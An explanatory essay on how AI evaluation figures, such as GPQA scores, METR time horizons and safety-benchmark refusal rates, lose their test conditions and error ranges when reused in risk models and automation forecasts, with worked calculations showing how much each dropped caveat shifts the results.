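# How AI evaluation results lose their conditions and uncertainty when reused in risk models

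## What an evaluation result says and what a risk model takes from it

An evaluation result is a figure obtained by testing an AI system on set tasks under stated conditions. The tasks often come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Companies publish results when they release a model, and independent groups rerun some of the tests. Forecasters then extrapolate from the figures, risk analysts multiply them by other numbers, and lawmakers have started to use them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues), a European Commission review of about 110 studies, points to several provisions of the EU's AI Act that incorporate benchmarks.

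An evaluation result holds for one model version, one set of tasks, one test setup and one date, within a range of error. People who reuse the figure often drop these conditions and treat it as a plain fact about the world. A figure's provenance is the record of where it came from, how it was produced and what has happened to it since. Provenance loss is the reuse of a figure without the record a reader needs to judge what it supports. This can happen without anyone lying, if each person who passes the figure on leaves a little out.

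### One model, one test, two scores

In October 2024 Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and claimed an accuracy of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran the model on the same benchmark 16 times and got a mean score of 0.55 ± 0.03, ten points lower.

Chance probably does not explain the gap between the two scores. Epoch AI does not state what the ± 0.03 stands for, but its charts show one standard error (the typical distance between a measured average and the true one). The arithmetic fits that reading, since a score near 55% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, averaged over many runs, has a standard error of at most about 0.035. The usual 95% interval, two standard errors either way, would then run from roughly 49% to 61%, and 65% lies outside it. Even this interval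 overstates how much the two scores could differ by chance, because most of the error comes from which questions are in the test, and both testers used the same ones.

Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings. It cannot identify which ones, because the people who run benchmarks often don't report their prompt or their temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Epoch AI does report its own settings. It uses the default temperature, gives no standing instructions before the question, and asks the model to reason step by step without showing it worked examples.

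Both scores can be correct, because each describes a different setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no single GPQA score, so anyone who needs one number for a calculation has to choose a score and should say which.

A complete result therefore includes the exact model version, the tasks, the prompts and the tools the model could use, since web search or a code interpreter can change a score a great deal. It also includes the number of attempts and how the tester combined them. Epoch AI averaged its 16 runs. A tester who gave credit if any of the 16 tries was correct would report a much higher score. For example, a model that solves a task on 10% of single tries will solve it at least once in 16 independent tries about 81% of the time. Either number might be the right one for a risk model, depending on whether the person using the AI can tell a good answer from a bad one and keep trying.

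The scoring rule belongs in the record too. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer that doesn't follow the required format. Under this rule, two older open models, Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, each averaged 15%, while random guessing gets 25%. The models were formatting their answers badly, but a reader who saw only "15%" would attribute the low score to a lack of scientific knowledge. The remaining parts of the record are the interval, which is the range in which the true value lies with a stated probability, and the date. The date matters because test questions leak into training data, so a later model may have seen them.

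### Where the figure enters a risk model

A risk model is a calculation that combines estimates of how often, how likely and how harmful an event is. In its simplest form:

risk = actors × attempts × probability of success × harm

In an invented example, 100 groups want to carry out a certain attack, each tries twice a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected loss is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $100 million a year. The four numbers multiplied together are the model's parameters, or required inputs. AI could increase any of them by bringing in groups that previously lacked the skill, making attempts cheaper and so more frequent, raising the success rate, or increasing the damage from each success. The increase that comes from using AI is called uplift.

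Test results mostly enter a risk model at the probability of success, which is the chance that a particular kind of person, using the AI model in the world and often against somebody who is trying to stop them, gets what they want. A benchmark score of 0.55 means that the AI model answered 55% of a particular list of questions correctly. To get from the score to the probability, an analyst has to assume that the test tasks resemble the steps of the attack, that the attacker will set up the AI model about as well as the tester did, and that nothing outside the test, such as buying materials or escaping notice, is the real bottleneck. Some modellers handle this by expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts. Others enter the score unchanged, which is tempting because it is also a number between 0 and 1 and also counts successes.

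The effect of an input error depends on the structure of the risk model. In the formula above, an error in the probability changes the result by the same proportion, so using 0.65 instead of 0.55 raises it by 18%. If the attack instead has five independent steps, each with that probability of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.116 with the higher input and 0.050 with the lower one. The choice of source then more than doubles the estimated risk. The ten-point gap, tolerable in the first calculation, is serious here, but an analyst who has seen only one of the two scores has no reason to check its effect.

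### Four kinds of loss

The limits of a result can fall away in four ways:

1. The interval disappears: "0.55 ± 0.03" becomes "55%".
2. The test conditions disappear: "65% with the developer's prompt and settings" becomes "65% on GPQA Diamond".
3. A broader skill takes the place of the measured one: "answers multiple-choice science questions" becomes "has expert knowledge of science".
4. The date or version disappears: "the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet" becomes "Claude".

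Evaluation results are often published without an uncertainty interval, so a risk model has none to carry over. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) used pass/fail rates as their main or only measure. Benchmarks typically report these rates as point estimates, which are single values with no range of error, and some call them probabilities of unsafe behaviour. The paper recommends "observed frequency" or "empirical rate" instead. This small change would help because it prompts readers to ask what was observed.

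A well-known example of lost test conditions comes from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles that tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI scored 88% on a restricted version of the test in December 2024, while the top three entries in that year's ARC competition had averaged 44.5%. OpenAI ran its model with what the paper describes as a "comparatively infinite" computing budget. The competitors had far less, and had already found that scores rise with the budget. Some of the difference comes from the model and some from the budget, but a reader who sees only the two percentages can't separate them and may conclude that OpenAI's system was about twice as good.

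Treating a measure of a narrow skill as a measure of a broad one is probably the worst of the four, because no error bar covers it. An interval around a GPQA score describes uncertainty about performance on questions like those in GPQA, not about whether the model could help somebody run a laboratory. Yu and colleagues give a parallel example from safety, where halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does. Benchmark makers encourage the confusion when they claim that a small set of tasks measures a broad ability. McGregor and colleagues examined 26 popular benchmarks and found that 16 had done nothing to guard against defining the task more broadly than the test could cover. Datasets also get used for purposes other than the one they were built for. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came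 from other domains.

Even careful people can confuse model versions. Anthropic gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet to two models, so a score recorded under the name alone could belong to either. A high score is also weaker evidence late in a benchmark's life than in its first month, because entrants may have tuned their systems to the test. The organisers of ARC-AGI suspect that roughly 10,000 evaluations over four years of competitions have made this possible, even though the test set is hidden.

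### Bad numbers with good records, and the reverse

Provenance loss is a separate problem from a flawed benchmark or risk model. Those 15% scores for Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 are poor measures of scientific knowledge, but Epoch AI publishes the rule that produced them and explains why they are so low, so readers who check the record can interpret them correctly.

A risk calculation can be wrong in the open as well. Yu and colleagues propose a way to turn a test result into an estimate of how often a model produces harmful content in actual use:

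calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in a benchmark that the model refused, and the prevalence is the share of real chatbot requests that fall into the same category. This calculation includes the attempts and success terms of the basic risk formula but leaves out harm. The paper applies it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The last column below is recalculated by multiplying the paper's inputs.

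| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Frequency printed by Yu and colleagues | Product of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The last two rows do not follow from the formula. The printed results show violent content as nearly ten times as frequent as sexual content, but applying the formula to the inputs makes sexual content about six times as frequent as violent content. The wider argument still holds, because exposure still differs greatly between categories with similar refusal rates. The method also assumes that a model refuses real users at the same rate as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. A reader can find all of this in a few minutes because the inputs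 are printed next to the outputs. If a later report quoted only the 1.15% for violence, its readers could not find the mistake without going back to the inputs.

In the opposite case, a sound number is separated from its documentation. The 0.55 ± 0.03 result is about as well documented as such figures get, with public test code and logs of individual runs. If someone copies it as "55%" into a spreadsheet column headed "scientific ability", the spreadsheet leaves out both the ± 0.03 and the documentation. Improving the exam questions or the risk model would not fix this.

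BenchRisk, by McGregor and colleagues, lists 57 ways in which a benchmark could give its user faulty information for a real decision, and 196 measures against them. Failures can arise in the test itself, for instance when developers can run it an unlimited number of times, or in how users read the results, for instance when scores appear without any uncertainty or users don't understand the charts. Of the 26 benchmarks assessed, only AILuminate, a safety benchmark, earned credit for studying with potential users how to present its results. This fits the history of the field, because researchers built most benchmarks for other researchers, who could be trusted to read the methods section.

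BenchRisk also produces scores. Each failure mode starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, and the risk is the product of the two. Allowing unlimited runs, for example, has a severity of 0.8. A benchmark that restricts runs lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, which reduces the risk to 0.24 and earns the benchmark 0.56 points. When scores are rescaled to a maximum of 100, GPQA gets 60 for intelligibility, 42 for how well it covers its subject and 5 for longevity. BenchRisk's list of failure modes is more useful than its ranking of benchmarks, because the severities are the team's own judgement, and when five members separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 measures. The top-ranked benchmark, AILuminate, also has a BenchRisk author among its makers, and work on it supplied many of the early entries in the list.

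BenchRisk also evaluates only a benchmark and its documentation, not how people reuse the results. A benchmark could get full marks and its results could still lose their error bars the first time someone pastes them into a slide.

### Older accounts of the same process

March and Simon (1993) described this in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, and called it "uncertainty absorption": someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence, then passes on the conclusion in place of the evidence. For example, a sales office might read many contradictory customer reports and send headquarters a single number for next year's demand. Headquarters never sees the reports, so it has to judge the number by how much it trusts the sales office. March and Simon did not regard this as malpractice. An organisation in which everyone reread all the evidence would get little done. But whoever summarises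 the evidence gains considerable influence, and it is very hard for the next office to recover the uncertainty that the summary left out.

The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar found something similar in science. Their *Laboratory Life* (1979), a study of a biology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, sorts scientific statements by the qualifications attached to them. Speculations are at one end, followed by claims that mention who found the result and by what method, then the unqualified assertions of textbooks, and finally things so obvious to insiders that nobody bothers to write them down. On this account, a statement becomes a fact as it loses its qualifications.

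Shedding qualifications may be how all knowledge gets established, but it is harmless only when a finding holds regardless of who measured it and how. One such finding is the chemical structure of a hormone, which Latour and Woolgar followed as it became an established fact. That structure stays the same when the laboratory changes its settings, whereas a GPQA score can move by ten points. The conditions are therefore part of what a GPQA result claims, and leaving them out makes it a different and usually false claim.

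In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) measured this process for one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief is that the muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein familiar from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. Greenberg searched the PubMed database for every English-language paper that addressed the belief, found 242, and mapped the 675 citations that connected their statements.

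Ten of the papers had original data relevant to the question. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the belief, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. Six weakened or refuted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten, though no one had rebutted the other six.

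Meanwhile, citations supporting the belief increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, and the number of supportive citation paths, meaning chains that lead from paper to paper, increased 777-fold to 220,553. Paths multiply very quickly in any dense network, so that last figure is less dramatic than it sounds. But the paths do show how few sources were behind the repetition, since 63% of them ran through a single review article, which contained no new data. Greenberg also found hypotheses that later papers cited as facts. One paper had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it for the plain statement that they come before the other damage. Of the 37 citations behind this claim about timing, nine led to papers that had nothing on timing.

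Greenberg's study covers only one belief in one area of medicine, so it cannot show how common the problem is. He did most of the coding himself, with a colleague checking 17% of the papers, and ran no experiments to test whether the belief was true. The study does show that citation alone can make a claim seem more certain. A risk report relies on the same kind of citation chain when it takes a score from a review article that took it from a company's announcement.

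A risk assessment can cite an evaluation with the right title and year and still use it to support a claim about something the evaluation never measured. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* distinguishes mistakes about what the cited work contains from mistakes in the details of the reference, such as a wrong name or date. Mistakes about content are much harder for human readers to detect.

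## METR's time horizon in forecasts of AI automation

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It is best known for a chart of the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Forecasters use the chart to predict when AI will automate programming, and investors watch it for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or ending. The Indian Express suggests in *How do you measure an AI boom?* that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market.

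The chart plots the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and defined as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR publishes its method, error ranges and a log of corrections, so a forecaster can look up almost every condition that applies to a figure.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

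METR has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a human one second and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them.

To find out how long a task is, METR pays skilled professionals to do it against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody tried the task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length. The AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and passes or fails each time. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

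p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, t / h is 1, so p is one half for any β.

METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. With these values, the curve gives the model an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 33% on a 40-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, so a reader who sees "12 hours" without "at 50% success" could overestimate the length of task the model completes 80% of the time by a factor of ten.

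To estimate an interval for the time horizon, METR randomly resamples its task families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It mainly reflects chance in which tasks are in the suite, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. It does not cover errors in the human completion times.

### The full result for Claude Opus 4.6

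METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the suite, so it comes from the shape of the fitted curve rather than from observed performance on tasks of that length. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can put a ceiling on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Lee also quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

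The long tasks also have the weakest human data. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of the suite. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

Most of the tasks are private, but the statements and solutions of about 15% are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving out the public tasks lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the horizons of most other models change by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation. METR guesses that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this sort of optimisation problem. If so, the 12-hour estimate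 is legitimate, but a handful of tasks still changed it by almost five hours.

A model's time horizon can fall when it passes more easy tasks and does no worse on the others. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Errors in the human times probably push the figure up too. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With that much noise, the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons rose, and extrapolating backwards. That gave horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes on all tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private ones.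 METR asks readers not to anchor on these numbers, since the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves (regularization), which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the suite, so a flatter curve fitted to its results reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR announced the error and corrected the values on its page, including the one for Opus 4.6. A forecaster who copied the February figure into a spreadsheet still has the old value unless someone has updated it.

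### How people misread the figure

In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, published with METR a list of ways people misread time horizons. Probably the most common misreading is that a model with a 12-hour horizon can work alone for 12 hours. The 12 hours are how long the task takes a human, and a model that succeeds at such a task usually finishes it much faster.

Kwa also cautions against treating the figures as precise. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are slightly more reliable, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, but he sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

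A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts the coffee-making horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet at about two minutes. The press has often left out this condition. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the trend as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, in a sentence that does not mention software. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus had already complained that social media posts applied the METR paper's findings to tasks in general, which the paper itself did not do.

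A 12-hour horizon also does not mean that a company can hand over all its tasks shorter than 12 hours. Kwa notes that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. The curve for Opus 4.6 reaches 98% at tasks of about one minute, though this figure should not be taken literally. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 varied tasks in each band of task length, and METR has about 230 in total.

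A subtler mistake, which could also seriously distort a risk model, is to read "half the time" as an even chance on every attempt at every task. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the OpenAI model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An analyst who assumed an independent 50% chance on every attempt would calculate an 87.5% chance of at least one success in three tries. If GPT-5 has an even chance only on the third with mixed results, the figure is about 62.5%.

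Witkin goes much further than Kwa. *Against the METR graph* argues that results on the benchmark are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived, which METR largely concedes, and that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. The second objection casts more doubt on the length of the horizons than on how fast they are growing. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but their doubling time would not change. The first objection is harder to answer, because more data from tidy tasks cannot show how fast models are improving at messy ones.

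### From 12 hours to a working month

METR's 2025 paper used a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, as its threshold for AI that could transform the economy. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives METR's two reasons. An AI that outperforms most experts who have a month to do the task would be able to write large applications and make scientific discoveries, and new employees start to be worth their salary after roughly a month.

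If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time left is easy to calculate:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, against about 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019. The fast rate gives 338 days and the slow one 747. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6, that is the difference between January 2027 and early 2028. (The 89 days also predate the March correction, so combining them with the corrected 12 hours mixes two versions of METR's results.)

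People disagree about which rate to extrapolate. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates from the new suite that time horizons are growing about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. But its author expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models practise on tasks and get rewarded for success, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. On this view, the faster growth is a one-off gain, and projecting it for years would be a mistake even if METR had measured it perfectly.

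The next table shows how the date changes with the starting horizon. It assumes a doubling time of four months, which is between METR's two rates. The horizons are METR's, and the last column follows from the formula.

| Starting value for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Change in the date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Published value | 11 h 59 min | none |
| Perfect score on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | 1.7 months later |
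| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 months later |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3 months later |
| Lower end of the interval | 5.3 h | 4.7 months later |
| Upper end of the interval | 66 h | 9.8 months earlier |

The whole interval spans about 15 months. The regularization error shifted the forecast by at most 1.3 months. These effects are modest because the formula takes the logarithm of the horizon, so if the horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast is wrong by one doubling time.

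As with the two GPQA scores, a dropped caveat matters more when the downstream calculation is more sensitive to it. A forecast of a date decades away could leave out the private-task result without harm. But suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 10 hours. Opus 4.6 would be above that threshold if its horizon were measured on all the tasks, and below it if only the private ones were used. A caveat that shifts the forecast by three months would therefore determine whether the rule applied.

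Kwa similarly defends the original paper, arguing that its important results were the long-run doubling time and the year in which the trend reaches 167 hours, which it put at 2030. He says neither depends much on any one model, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. But he also passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so if METR's estimates for them are systematically off, it could be misjudging the size of the 2025 speed-up in progress, on which the short-term forecasts depend.

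A forecaster can keep these caveats in view and still revise a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. (She has since joined METR.) After the Opus 4.6 result came out weeks later, she decided that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative. In the same passage, she gives the result's interval and writes that she does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

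### Inside the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its forecast started from METR's time horizon trend. The group says it asked forecasters and experts for ranges on how fast horizons double and what horizon would match the best human programmers. One expert's central guess for the required horizon was six weeks, with an 80% range of 16 to 4,000 hours. Eli Lifland, the group's in-house forecaster, gave a range that reached 1,200 years.

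Lifland was unsure how well METR's tasks represented real work, and he thought an AI might need an absurdly long horizon on the benchmark, such as 1,200 years, to have a horizon of a few months on real projects. He included this doubt in the calculation as a very wide range. This is a crude way to keep a caveat, but it let the caveat affect the answer, which a footnote would not have done.

In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with a larger model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company. METR's results bear on four of the inputs:

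1. The time horizon of current models.
2. The present doubling time.
3. The 80% time horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder.
4. A growth factor, which sets whether each doubling takes more or less effort than the one before.

The model combines these with projections of computing power and of how much AI speeds up its own development. It runs many simulations with different values, so it does not depend on point estimates alone. Its makers warn that only some of the values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

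AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) switched to METR's new task suite and added three models, including Opus 4.6. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Both estimates were still well above METR's figure of 89 days. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he requires of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, though the December post had given his median as mid-2032.

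In a simplified calculation, Kokotajlo's change to the doubling time accounts for about three quarters of the reduction in the time needed to reach the required horizon. The calculation starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and counts a work-year as about 2,000 hours. With a required horizon of three work-years and a doubling time of 5.5 months, steady growth would take 68 months. Changing only the doubling time reduces this to 49 months, and also lowering the required horizon to one work-year reduces it to 43.

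The update does not mention METR's correction of 3 March or the interval for Opus 4.6. The missing correction hardly matters, because the group may have used the corrected values anyway, and the penalty had made 80% horizons too short rather than too long. The missing interval matters more, because the Opus 4.6 result is one of the noisiest METR has published and it affected three inputs: the current horizon, the doubling time and the required horizon. All three changes moved the date closer, so if the result was too high by chance, the errors do not cancel out. The group also cites evidence from outside the benchmark, though, such as the more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic's coding tool was earning by early February.

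None of these inputs compares with the growth factor. Kwa reports that it alone can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to set it by. A stripped-down version shows why. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

A time horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes must double 10.7 times to reach one work-year. With T at four months, this takes 43 months if every doubling takes equally long, 27 months if each is 10% quicker than the last, and 71 months if each is 10% slower. The faster and slower cases are more than three and a half years apart, yet nobody could detect a 10% change in either direction in the data so far.

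When r is below 1, infinitely many doublings take only T / (1 − r) months, which is 40 months in this example. This total does not depend on the current horizon, so a model with a horizon of one minute and a model with a horizon of one day would both reach an infinite horizon in 40 months. The more a forecast relies on accelerating doublings, the more it depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve rather than on METR's measurements of particular models.

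The AI Futures Project's case for this shape is theoretical. The group argues that AI systems will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite, and that steady doubling can never produce an infinite horizon. *Beyond The Last Horizon* adds that long projects draw on general skills such as planning and organisation, so going from one year to 100,000 years should take fewer new skills than going from one second to one day. Kwa also finds the argument for an infinite horizon good. But the argument shows only that the curve must bend eventually, and the forecast depends on whether it bends at a horizon of, say, two days or ten years.

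METR found that steady doubling fitted the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity in finite time. One critic of the *AI 2027* model pointed out that METR's steady trend had held up for most of a year after publication, while the accelerating one had not. The critic wanted to see the new model tested against real data before trusting it. The model's website lets users choose steady or even slowing growth instead. One user who chose steady growth in the December version got a forecast of 2042 for the Automated Coder. That is much later than the 43 months above would suggest, partly because growth in the supply of computing power also slows in the model.

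Lifland adjusts the model's forecast by hand to allow for mistakes in the model. In December his inputs gave a median of late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the earlier model's forecast and was glad he had. The December adjustment moved the forecast by about a year and a half, more than any of the changes to Opus 4.6's horizon in the table, so his judgement about the model's flaws affected the forecast more than METR's error bars did.

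### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these projections with figures that AI companies had published about their own work. He calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

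Naam's estimates on METR's scale are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and Naam uses a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. He also raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers who give AI ambiguous or impossible tasks, which makes the gap smaller than it is in the raw data.

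Part of the gap comes from METR's human testers, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project. METR acknowledges that people who know the work would be faster, and Naam cites an estimate that they could be up to ten times faster. Even if they were, a gap of about three to four times would remain. The rest might come from the messiness of real work, since METR has found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the results as a whole.

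More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the underlying success rates over a longer period. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

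Fitting METR's curve to these rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints, gives a rough check. The 80% horizon goes from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October, which supports Naam. The 50% horizon, however, goes from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. Two data points make the fit fragile, especially at 80%, where the estimate lies far outside the range of task lengths. Still, OpenAI's agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, so the same data can show progress that nearly keeps pace with the benchmark or hardly any progress, depending on the success rate used.

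This matters for forecasts of automation because the AI Futures Project defines its milestone by the 80% horizon. Success rates also varied widely between the kinds of work included in OpenAI's average. The company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. A forecaster estimating when AI can do all the coding should probably look at the lowest of these rates before the average.

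### METR's newest task suite

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended tasks. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks partly answer Witkin and Naam, since they cover the kind of work that METR's critics said it had left out.

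According to the current headline figure, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the figure from an article on the news site The Information. Both articles also state that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the chart showed a doubling every seven months. Four months is closer to later estimates of the recent trend, so the articles seem to attribute a newer estimate to the older chart.

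Faisal's sentence about the work week gives no success rate. If the figure is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, METR's one-month mark of 167 hours is about two doublings away, or seven months at the new rate. If it is an 80% horizon, and the curve is about as steep as Opus 4.6's, the 50% horizon is already around 400 hours and AI passed the one-month mark some time ago. The first reading is much more likely because METR's headline figure has usually been the 50% horizon, but only readers who already know that can tell.

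## A benchmark index and the claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed

Two weeks before METR released its new task suite, it published another figure that others soon repeated without its conditions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of AI progress as a threshold.

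Anthropic scores its models on many tasks, combines the scores into an index and tracks the index over time. METR divides the recent slope of the index by the earlier slope, and readers compare the ratio with that threshold. Each step replaces several numbers with one, and the next person to use that number can no longer see what went into it.

### From task scores to one index

The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI. No single benchmark suits both an early model and a recent one, because the early model fails nearly everything on a hard test and the recent one passes nearly everything on an easy test. Epoch AI gets around this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together:

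score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. Capability has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning capability values to two reference models.

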